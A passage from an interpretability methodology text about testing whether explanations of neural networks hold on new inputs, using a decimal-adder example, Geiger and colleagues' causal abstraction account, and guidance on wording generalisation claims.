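Researchers can often say why an explanation should hold for longer inputs but can't prove it. In that case, they can list the explanation's assumptions and, for each one, construct inputs on which the network would behave differently if the assumption were false.

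One assumption about the imaginary decimal adder is that a carry can travel any distance. Random sums hardly test this, because a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The chance that two random 20-digit numbers contain ten such columns in a row is about one in a billion. The sum 99,999,999,999,999,999,999 + 1 tests a long carry directly, and the researcher can repeat the test with carries that start and stop at different columns.

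| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| A carry can travel any distance | Long runs of columns that add up to 9, with and without a carry entering |
| Every column uses the same step | Each possible pair of digits in each column, with a carry of 0 and of 1 |
| Distant digits do not matter | Change digits further to the left and check that the current output digit stays the same |
| The length of the numbers does not matter | Numbers of unequal length, leading zeros, and more digits than in training |
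| Nothing outside the explanation affects the answer | Inputs that change components which were constant on the covered inputs |

For 20-digit numbers, the second row requires 3,900 combinations of column, digits and carry. The last row is a search for omitted branches.

The researcher should write down the explanation's predictions before running the tests, including any predicted failures. If they then test random inputs from one of these families, the Occam bound limits the disagreement rate within that family. It gives no limit for families the researcher did not think of, which is the main reason designed tests are weaker than a proof.

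*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a philosophical reason for judging explanations by tests on new inputs. On its account, a network implements an algorithm if someone can match the algorithm's variables to parts or patterns of the network, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. But this condition is too easy to meet if any matching is allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it.

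Geiger and colleagues accept this minimal definition of implementation but deny that it is enough for a good explanation. People rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already observed. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new circumstances, and the matching has to use patterns that the system will use again on new inputs.

In the main example, a child sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and compares the two results. If a child who can tell up from down uses this algorithm, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent "these two are the same"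 does so only for a limited range of objects. For a language model that judges whether a price lies between two others, a similar test is to change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

The same account gives some reason to trust short explanations. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the principles that describe a task briefly may resemble those an effective learner uses, and they cite evidence that people and neural networks both favour compressible solutions. If so, a short explanation is a reasonable first guess about what a network will do on new inputs. But this depends on how the particular system learns. In the experiments by Abudy and colleagues, ordinary training moved networks away from exact solutions that had short descriptions. Researchers can use a short explanation to decide what to test first, but they still need to run the test.

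### Wording the claim

A claim about new inputs should specify those inputs, whether it concerns the network's correctness or the explanation's accuracy, and any unchecked premises. These examples use the networks discussed above.

| Evidence | A claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Agreement on every string up to N(c) | "If the network's behaviour is equivalent to an automaton with at most 20 states, this explanation of at most 20 states predicts its answer for every string. We checked all strings of up to 38 symbols." |
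| Exhaustive check | "In this number format, the network gives the correct remainder for all 10,201 pairs." |
| Proof by induction | "The network adds any two numbers of up to 815 digits correctly. The proof uses the 20,100 cases we ran and a limit, derived from the parameters, on the influence of all other tokens." |
| Designed tests | "The explanation predicted the network's output in all our tests, which varied carry length, column and number length up to 40 digits. We do not know whether it holds for longer numbers or for kinds of input we did not test." |
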